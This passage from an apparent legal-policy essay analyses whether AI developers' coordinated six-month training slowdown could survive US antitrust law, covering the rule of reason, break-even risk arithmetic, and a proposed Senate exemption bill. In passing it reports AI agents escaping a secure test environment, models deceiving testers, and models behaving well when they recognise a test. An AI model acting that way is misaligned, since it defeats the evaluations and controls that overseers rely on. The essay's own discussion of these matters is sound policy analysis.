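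Competition authorities have acted against agreements to delay better technology before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements made the air dirtier, whereas a slowdown in AI is meant to prevent harm, but a court that applied the per se rule would not consider that difference.

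To avoid the per se rule, the developers could try to make the slowdown part of a larger joint project. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to restrictions that are "ancillary", meaning that they help a legitimate joint venture to work, rather than "naked", meaning that they only restrict competition. Suppose the four developers set up a shared safety laboratory and lend it the staff and chips they would otherwise use for training. A promise not to start large training runs might then be ancillary, because the laboratory needs those resources. A promise not to release new models would be harder to defend, because releasing a finished model would take few resources from the laboratory.

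Felstead thinks a court might also be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test, because the danger is catastrophic and threatens people who have no dealings with the companies. That is possible, but the engineers' case would still be an obstacle to any argument that competition itself is too dangerous.

### How much of the danger would be in dispute?

If the court applies the rule of reason, the danger may be the easiest part of the developers' defence to prove. The subscribers in *Buist* do not claim that the companies are faking their fears, and the subscribers' own lawyer has told the press that AI could kill everyone. That remark is not evidence, but it would make it awkward for the subscribers to tell a jury that the danger is imaginary.

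The developers would still have to prove more than rapid progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.8 times during a six-month slowdown. The developers could use this figure to show how quickly they are running out of time to make the next models safe, but the subscribers could use it to show how much better the products would have become. The figure does not measure how likely the more capable models are to harm anyone, and Anthropic itself accepts that the growth could level off.

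Anthropic warns that small faults in today's models could get worse as AI systems build their successors. The developers could test the first part of this claim by having one model help train another and checking whether the second has the same faults. If it did, the court would have evidence of a mechanism but would still not know whether six months would be enough to fix the problem.

### What would six months change?

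A six-month halt in training may delay dangerous AI by much less than six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

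If the same proportion applied to the contract in the example, a six-month slowdown would postpone dangerous capabilities by 9 to 13 days. The true figure could be much higher, because Anthropic stopped only one part of its work while its rivals kept going, whereas in the example four leading developers stop together. Nobody can say with any confidence how much higher, because the forecasters' figure comes from a model of AI progress rather than a measurement.

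The contract forbids training a model larger than each developer's current largest, but it lets researchers use small models to look for better training methods, which they could apply on the day the contract ends. Developers would also have bought more chips by then. If the number of chips they own doubles every year, they will have about 1.4 times as many after six months, and a training run that would have taken four months could take less than three. The contract could prevent this by also restricting small experiments and limiting training after the six months, but it would then harm competition more and be harder to defend.

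Even a real six-month delay reduces the chance of catastrophe only if the safety work makes the next models less dangerous and developers outside the contract do not catch up too much.

A simple formula shows how these effects combine:

P(disaster) = (1 − q) × c + q × r.

Here q is the chance that an outsider is the first to build a dangerously capable model, c is the chance of disaster if one of the four builds it first, and r is the chance of disaster if an outsider does. Suppose that without the contract q is 10 percent, c is 5 percent and r is 8 percent, so the total risk of disaster is 5.3 percent. If six months of safety work would lower c to 4 percent, the total risk under the contract depends on how much the outsiders catch up.

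| Chance that an outsider is first | Total risk | Effect of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | Large reduction |
| 30% | 5.2% | Small reduction |
| 40% | 5.6% | Increase |

With these invented figures, the contract makes people safer only if the outsiders' chance of being first, q, stays below about 32 percent. A tribunal would have to estimate q with and without the contract, and know how much the safety work achieves.

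Past results would give the developers some evidence about the outsiders. If a fifth developer has usually needed a year to match the leaders' models, it is unlikely to overtake them in six months. Outsiders often learn from the leaders' new models, so they might also slow down if the leaders stopped releasing any, which complicates the estimate. The developers would have much less evidence about how careful an outsider would be.

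Anthropic's statements give the plaintiffs some support. Felstead quotes the company as saying that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it helps the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic wanted several well-funded labs "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The contract has an auditor, but it does not meet Anthropic's condition about other countries if all four developers are American, as the defendants in *Buist* are.

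Anthropic's delay could also produce useful evidence about safety work. If the company keeps good records, it can compare the faults its staff found and fixed during the six weeks with what the same staff usually achieve while a large model is in training. A large difference would support the claim that a pause leaves more time for safety. This would be much better evidence than executives' opinions on whether the time was useful, though it would not show that the faults could have led to mass death.

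### Would something milder do as well?

*Buist* is before a court in the Ninth Circuit, so the subscribers would need an alternative that is virtually as effective as a joint slowdown. They have already named a candidate, each company slowing down independently.

Anthropic has now done so. About a week after the lawsuit began, Fortune reported that OpenAI was also pausing training, for the second time, after its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. The subscribers could reasonably argue that these companies can take precautions without their rivals' agreement.

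The developers would answer that a company can take a short break alone but not a long one. Anthropic wrote before its own delay that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not give society more time to decide what to do. That argument is stronger if a six-week delay by one company postpones the danger by only two or three days. But the same estimate would also show the judge how little a halt in training may achieve. The developers would need evidence that stopping together is much more effective than stopping separately, which the estimate for Anthropic alone does not provide.

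Internal records might settle part of this dispute. If Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety staff asked for three more months and the executives refused because a rival was about to release a model, the court would have direct evidence that competition had cut a pause short. If the staff got all the time they asked for, the case for acting together would look much weaker. Felstead gives an older example from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab stopped. Felstead says this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. But the labs may simply have disagreed with the letter, so their response is weak evidence of what they would do about a danger they had found in their own models.

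The plaintiffs could also propose shared testing, with a pause only for models that fail. Customers would still get every new model that passed, and safety work would focus on the models that needed it. A fixed six-month halt is better only if the tests miss the danger, which they might, because a model can behave well when it recognises a test. But the developers would then have to explain how they will know it is safe to resume after six months. The end date is arbitrary if they can't trust any test, and if they can trust some, they could have used those from the start.

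This is a strong argument against the contract as written, but the subscribers in *Buist* might hesitate to make it. They would be proposing an arrangement between rivals that could itself be unlawful if one company's failed test stopped another company's work.

Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* says the subscribers would prefer binding safety rules from governments, with public accountability. A law could well be more effective than a private contract, which cannot bind outsiders. But a less restrictive alternative is normally something the defendants could do themselves, and they cannot pass a law. Felstead sees no sign that such a law is imminent. A court may still tell the companies to take their case to Congress, as the Supreme Court told the engineers, but it would then be deciding who should make the choice, not whether a less restrictive measure would work.

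### A small chance multiplied by a huge loss

If the developers get past all of this and the court weighs benefit against harm, break-even analysis would seem to give them an easy win. A generous assumption is that the slowdown costs consumers $10 billion. That is about what 83 million people paying $20 a month would spend on their subscriptions in six months, and a subscription keeps some value even if it stops improving. The loss is the same as before, the lives of all 340 million Americans at $13 million each, or about $4,400 trillion.

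Dividing $10 billion by that figure gives about 1 in 440,000, so the slowdown is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of the catastrophe by at least that much.

The exact value of a life makes little difference. At $14 million, the required reduction in risk is 1 in 476,000. If a court counted only the lives of the 83 million subscribers, the required reduction would be about 1 in 108,000, which is still tiny. So although the rule that a benefit must reach consumers in the market excludes much of the developers' argument, it would hardly affect this calculation.

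No forecasting method can detect a change of that size. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent without the slowdown, the developers would need to show that the slowdown lowers it to 4.9998 percent. Survey respondents mostly give round numbers. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster differed by 2.6 percentage points on the chance of extinction, more than 11,000 times the change the developers would need to show.

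Even if researchers could rerun history with and without the slowdown and count the catastrophes, they would need about 150 billion Earths in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

The developers could reply that they do not need to measure such a small change. If they could show that the slowdown reduces the risk by at least 1 in 1,000, that reduction would be far above the break-even point, and the exact figure would not matter.

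This is a good reply if the court already knows that the slowdown reduces the risk, but the slowdown could increase the risk if outsiders catch up. Suppose the judge sees a 51 percent chance that the slowdown lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, and a 49 percent chance that it raises the probability by the same amount. The expected reduction is 1 in 50,000, worth about $88 billion. That exceeds the $10 billion that consumers would lose, so the judge should approve the slowdown. If the percentages were reversed, the slowdown would have an expected cost of about $98 billion, including the loss to consumers, and the judge should forbid it. The decision would therefore depend on the difference between 51 and 49 percent, and nobody can judge AI risk that precisely. The loss to consumers, which is what the antitrust case is supposed to be about, would hardly affect the decision.

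### Would the same sum excuse anything?

The larger problem is that other companies could use the same calculation to defend their own agreements. Four AI developers could fix prices, charge their customers an extra $10 billion and argue that higher profits reduce the pressure to release their next models. To justify the overcharge, they would need to claim only that it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 440,000. Airlines could agree to cancel flights and argue that less travel would slow the next pandemic. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, so no plaintiff could disprove these claims. If the calculation were a defence by itself, any cartel could avoid the ban by naming a catastrophe that its agreement might make slightly less likely.

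This calculation can also be used to argue against almost anything. A plaintiff could claim that shared safety testing makes developers overconfident and so raises the chance of disaster by 1 in 440,000. The expected harm would be $10 billion, which might exceed any measurable benefit of the testing. The method does not help a court decide, because it can justify both an agreement and a ban on it, depending on which side's account is used.

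Someone who worries about AI could fairly answer that a court would also err by ignoring how much is at stake. Suppose, for simplicity, that the slowdown either reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 or does nothing. If the court allows a slowdown that does nothing, consumers lose $10 billion, or about $29 for each American. If it forbids one that would have worked, the expected loss is $4.4 trillion, or $13,000 for each American. On these figures, the court should forbid the slowdown only if it is more than 99.7 percent sure that the slowdown does nothing.

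The reply is strongest when the restriction cannot plausibly make the danger worse. It could apply to an agreement between the four developers to share warnings about new faults, as long as they kept the details from people who might exploit them. Such an agreement does customers little harm, and it is hard to see how it would help a careless outsider overtake the developers. The reply is much weaker for a slowdown, because the court could make a mistake costing trillions of dollars whether it allows or forbids one.

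A court could refuse to weigh the size of a claimed catastrophe until the developers have shown by ordinary evidence that the restriction probably reduces the danger, and until it has considered milder measures. Price fixing would fail this standard because nothing makes the developers spend the extra profit on safety. The airlines would struggle to explain why they cannot wait until a pandemic starts. A pause that starts when a model fails a test would do better, because the developers could point to the failed test, say what they were repairing and let their customers have everything else. The six-month contract falls between these cases. The developers can plausibly explain how it might help, but they would need evidence about the outsiders and about how the time would be used before the court could count the size of the catastrophe in their favour.

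*Buist* may never require anyone to do this calculation. The Ninth Circuit treats the final weighing as a brief check on the earlier steps, and a jury would not have to explain how it weighed harm to subscribers against lives. The companies also have strong reasons not to let the case get that far. If a jury found that they had cost subscribers $10 billion, the law would triple the damages to $30 billion. Felstead adds that they could face further class actions, as well as lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides. A company's lawyer might therefore advise against signing even if they thought the slowdown was probably lawful and probably wise.

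## How could the law change what has to be proved?

A lawyer who advises an AI company not to join a slowdown worries mainly about what the company would have to prove later, and to whom. Congress or the competition agencies could change both. The Furman panel wanted British merger law to accept a lower probability of harm, but the American proposals on AI safety mostly don't rely on probabilities. Under these proposals, the companies would have to prove something else, or officials would review the plan before it starts.

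| Approach | Who must prove what? | To whom, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| Present law, under the rule of reason | The developers: a benefit that the court can count | A judge or jury, after somebody sues |
| A bill introduced in July 2026 | The developers: good faith and an exclusive safety purpose | A judge or jury, after somebody sues |
| The same bill, when the government wants to stop a sincere slowdown | The Attorney General: a likely increase in the danger | A judge, once the government sues |
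| A letter from the Justice Department or the FTC | Formally nobody, but the developers must satisfy the agency | The agency, before the slowdown starts |
| A law that orders developers to stop | Depends on the law, but probably that a model has crossed a threshold | Probably a regulator, before work continues |

### A defence based on purpose

Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on July 23, 2026. The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information and lend each other staff, software or other help to deal with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce such a risk.

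The bill covers six risks. AI might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. It might become much harder for people to oversee or shut down, or improve itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran might steal a model or develop one that seriously threatens national security. The last risk is unauthorised access to a model, if it could lead to any of these or would benefit one of those countries.

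A covered risk is the "potential" for AI to do one of these things, and the bill does not say how high the probability must be. The four developers in the example would easily meet this definition. They fear that people will not be able to control the next generation of models, and tests in which current models deceive their testers are decent evidence that this could happen. They would not have to prove to a judge that the chance of disaster is 5 percent rather than 0.38 percent.

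The developers would instead have to prove, on the ordinary civil standard, that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill makes this an affirmative defence, so the plaintiffs do not have to disprove it. The trial would be mostly about why the developers stopped, and much less about what would have happened if they had carried on.

That would remove most of the obstacles the developers face today. The Supreme Court told the engineers to take their fears to Congress, and here Congress would have acted. The developers would not have to show that the contract reduces the danger or that their own customers benefit, and the plaintiffs could not defeat the exemption just by proving that joint testing would have worked as well. Nobody would weigh the customers' loss against anything, so even a very expensive delay with a tiny benefit could be lawful.

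### Catching a pretext

The closest precedent is the patient care defence in the chiropractors' case. The AMA had to prove that concern for patients was its dominant motive, and it did. The bill's requirement of an "exclusive" purpose is stricter, because it allows only an "insubstantial part" of the companies' action to have any other purpose.

Few business decisions have only one motive. A company that halts a training run saves a lot of money on chips and electricity, and it can keep selling its existing models without fear that a rival will make them obsolete. Its executives will know this even if they sincerely fear a catastrophe. Because the definition refers to parts of the action, a court might apply it only to extra terms, such as a clause about discounts in a contract that is otherwise about safety, or it might let a jury reject the defence because the company's finance staff welcomed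 the savings. The first reading would make the exemption much easier to use, but the bill does not settle which is right.

Before starting a coordinated delay, the companies must write to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, naming the specific risk and describing what they will restrict. They do not have to wait for a reply, but putting their reason in writing beforehand makes it hard to invent a better one for the trial. The defendants in *Buist v. Anthropic* could not use this part of the bill for anything they agreed to before sending a notice.

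Suppose the notice says that the next models might help terrorists make a virus. A plaintiff could ask which biology tests raised this concern, and why the agreement also stops work on a model that only makes pictures. Staff records would show whether anybody worked on safeguards during the delay. If the companies extended the delay in the week they learned that a competitor's launch was late, a jury would want to know why. Evidence of the danger would still help show whether the executives were sincere, because those who never had their models tested would struggle to show that they feared the models.

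These checks would catch liars better than people who are sincere but wrong. The AMA lost because it failed to prove that its fear was reasonable and that nothing milder would have protected patients, and the bill doesn't require proof of either. A court might decide that ignoring contrary evidence is bad faith, but Judge Getzendanner found that the AMA's committee was closed-minded and still accepted that the association was sincere.

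The Justice Department could use the notice only for a possible injunction. It would also have to withhold the notice from the public, because a description of a model's weakness could help an attacker. But private plaintiffs are supposed to be one of the safeguards, and customers may never find out that an agreement delayed several companies' products. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the companies to publish their names and the length of the delay.

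The sponsors' press release, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes a ban on price fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts. In the bill's text, that ban limits only the exemption for sharing information and help, not the exemption for coordinated delays. Developers who fixed prices would probably still lose, since they would find it hard to present a higher price as a way of delaying AI, and harder to prove that safety was its only purpose.

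The bill leaves a bigger gap for boycotts, because it protects agreements to limit the development of AI without specifying whose AI. The four developers could tell the Justice Department that they planned to refuse computing power to a fifth developer they considered reckless, and then claim the exemption. A court might read the exemption as covering only the companies' own models, but one more sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

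### A sincere delay that increases the danger

The bill deals with the possibility that a slowdown backfires. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law, despite the exemption, if the conduct is "reasonably likely" to cause an overall increase in the covered risks. If nobody knew whether the slowdown helped, the developers could lose under the rule of reason, but under the bill the government would lose, unless courts took "reasonably likely" to mean something well below 50 percent.

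The government's best evidence might come from the bill's supporters. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by Tim Schnabel and Crane, argues for the bill and discloses that Schnabel's Law Reform Institute advised its sponsors. It cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that the lead of American models over foreign ones had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to between four and six. On those figures, a six-month halt in the United States could be long enough for Chinese developers to catch up.

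The developers would answer that Chinese companies narrowed the gap partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If the Americans released nothing new, the Chinese companies would have less to copy. Both effects are real, and the Attorney General would have to show that the first is probably larger. It might be possible to estimate how much Chinese models depend on distillation, so this question is easier to resolve than a dispute about the chance of extinction.

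Only the Attorney General can make this argument, not subscribers or state governments. The companies would not owe damages for a delay they agreed to in good faith, even if it made everyone less safe. This limit is defensible, because a company would be unlikely to join any delay if it might owe triple damages for an honest mistake about its effects. But it leaves the public dependent on whether the Attorney General takes an interest in the subject.

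An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given the agencies more power. Representative Bob Latta offered it in June 2026. It would have required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and the companies would have lost the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". An agency could have used the word "unreasonably" to object that a delay harmed customers far too much for what it achieved. The July bill leaves out this ground and the FTC's role.

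The July bill from Schiff and Banks also protects more than the earlier proposals, because it expressly covers agreements to delay. Latta's amendment covered companies that exchanged information or help to coordinate a delay, but a court could have held that the delay itself was still unlawful. The amendment to the annual defence bill that Schiff and Banks filed, which the Congressional Record printed on July 13, 2026, ten days before their separate bill, had the same limit.

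Neither route has gone smoothly. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. The legislation-tracking website PolicySoup lists the separate bill, in its entry *S. 5105 (119th)*, as being before the Senate Judiciary Committee, with no hearings recorded.

### The cybersecurity precedent

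Supporters describe the bill as an extension of what Congress did for cybersecurity. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some companies would not share information about cyberattacks with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said they did not think antitrust law was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". This statement of the agencies' view did not change what anyone would have to prove in court.

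Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which provides that companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information about cyber threats, or helping each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. Schnabel and Crane accept that the Act may not have made much more conduct lawful. They think it mainly gave companies certainty, since a policy statement cannot protect them from private plaintiffs or claims under state law.

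This is a good precedent for the first half of the new bill. If one bank tells another which internet address an attack came from, neither bank's customers lose anything. Information about distillation is similar. AI companies could compare suspicious accounts and patterns of questions, but Meserole testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. The benefit of such exchanges is clear without an estimate of catastrophic risk.

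The precedent gives much less support to coordinated delays, which do take something from customers. The press release from Senator Jim Banks's office quotes 16 supporters of the bill, including Google, the Heritage Foundation and Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. They praise sharing threat information and coordinating defences, but none mentions delaying a model.

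Schnabel and Crane defend coordinated delays, but their examples are much narrower than a six-month halt. In the first, several companies would initially release their newest models only to trusted partners, so that Chinese developers could not immediately distil them. The companies would have to act together, because access to any one of several similar models would be enough for distillation. In the second, they would all give the government more than 30 days to examine a new model before release, which one company might not want to do alone. The purpose of this second delay would be easier to prove, because people outside the companies would use the time to look for the danger. That is also a better reason for a delay than the developers' promise to be careful. The bill would protect both kinds of delay on the same terms.

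The 2015 law also had an expiry date. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a stopgap was keeping the law's protections in force until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries wanted them extended through 2035. The AI bill has no expiry date. Adding one would make Congress review how the companies had used their exemption before renewing it, which would be a useful check on something this new.

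### Letters and guidelines

Companies can already ask the government about a plan before carrying it out. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue an advisory opinion. Neither procedure formally requires proof, but the companies have to describe the plan and convince the agency that it is harmless enough to leave alone.

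A favourable letter would help the four developers, because a federal lawsuit is one of their greatest fears. But the Justice Department can change its mind, and its answer covers only the facts in the request. The letter would not stop subscribers or a state attorney general from suing, and a judge who thought the contract was unlawful per se would not have to follow it. Business review letters are normally public, unlike the notices under the bill, so customers would at least learn about the plan.

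Schnabel and Crane object that the agencies often take months to answer, while a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may need to call a competitor that day. The agencies can be faster. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests related to public health within a week of getting the necessary information. A week is still too slow for a warning about an attack in progress, but it should be tolerable for companies that plan to stop work for six months.

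Another existing law guarantees that joint research and production is judged under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. It helps little here because informal exchanges between researchers rarely involve an arrangement that companies can register, and because the law was written for firms that want to develop something together, which is nearly the opposite of agreeing to slow down.

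Guidelines would apply more widely than a letter. The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether to replace the guidelines. Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a former general counsel of the FTC, welcomed the inquiry. Several comments asked for advice about AI safety. The agencies had issued no such advice by August, and antitrust experts were still calling for it in November.

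Felstead wants new guidelines to describe when a pause would come under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. Developers would then know which cases the agencies were likely to bring, and judges sometimes find such guidelines persuasive. But the agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court. If *Professional Engineers* prevents a court from considering the danger, guidelines that allow evidence of it will not help a developer sued by a subscriber.

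Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still prefer guidance to an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them in November how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety, and it quotes seven answers anonymously. Several thought the rule of reason could already deal with genuine cooperation. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses. The same expert argued that agencies can correct bad guidance more easily than Congress can correct a bad statute.

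This last point is sound, but agencies can also withdraw guidance easily, as any developer that relied on the old guidelines found in December 2024. Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test results, since the rule of reason already treats such sharing fairly favorably. It would be a weak basis for a halt in training, where the legal risk comes mostly from the courts and private plaintiffs.

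Even under the bill, developers could not be completely certain that a joint delay was legal. A judge can rarely decide what people intended without hearing from them, so a sincere company might still have to hand over its emails and go to trial. If the jury suspected a second motive, the company could owe triple damages. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to share information under the exemption but stay out of a joint delay.

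### Suspicion of the companies

Some opponents of an exemption doubt that the companies are sincere. On September 15, three days after Dario Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (a moat, in business, is whatever keeps competitors out) reported that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

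Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but asking for both regulations and an exemption is poor evidence of what the companies want. Large companies might ask for both to limit competition, since they can afford to comply with regulations that would ruin a small one, and an exemption would let them agree not to outdo each other in the meantime. A company that was truly afraid of its technology would also want regulations, to restrain developers who refused to join a voluntary slowdown, and an exemption to cover the years before those regulations arrived. The companies' internal records would be better evidence of their motives, and the bill would make those records central to the trial.

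Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks without waiting for new leadership in Washington. Those who share their view could agree on much with the bill's supporters. Talks about how to test a model need little or no new legal protection, and a public record of them would help show whether the companies ever discussed anything else.

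The EU's competition chief has gone further, taking the view that competition reduces the risks of AI. If that is right, a slowdown does harm even when everyone involved is sincere, and a test of purpose would not detect that harm. The American bill would make the Attorney General prove the harm, but the developers would still have to prove the benefit under Article 101(3), because an American exemption has no force in Europe. The same four companies could therefore win in California by showing why they stopped, but lose in Brussels because they could not show that stopping had helped.

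### A legal duty to stop

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. Nobody would then have to defend a private agreement or explain its purpose.

The evidence would also be easier to handle. Suppose the law said that a developer must stop if its model gives a novice enough help to complete certain steps in making a virus. Testers could give novices the model and count how many complete those steps. The regulator would not have to calculate the chance that somebody will use the model to kill millions of people, because Congress would already have decided that this ability was dangerous enough to require the developer to stop. If the developer sued, a court would probably give the regulator some of the deference that the Environmental Protection Agency received over lead in petrol.

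Congress would still have to choose the threshold using the same disputed forecasts a judge would face. But it can act on an unproven danger and change the threshold when better tests are available. It could also apply the duty to every developer that sells in the United States, including a fifth developer that would never have signed the contract. Developers that sell only abroad could continue, so the law could fail for the same reason a private slowdown might.
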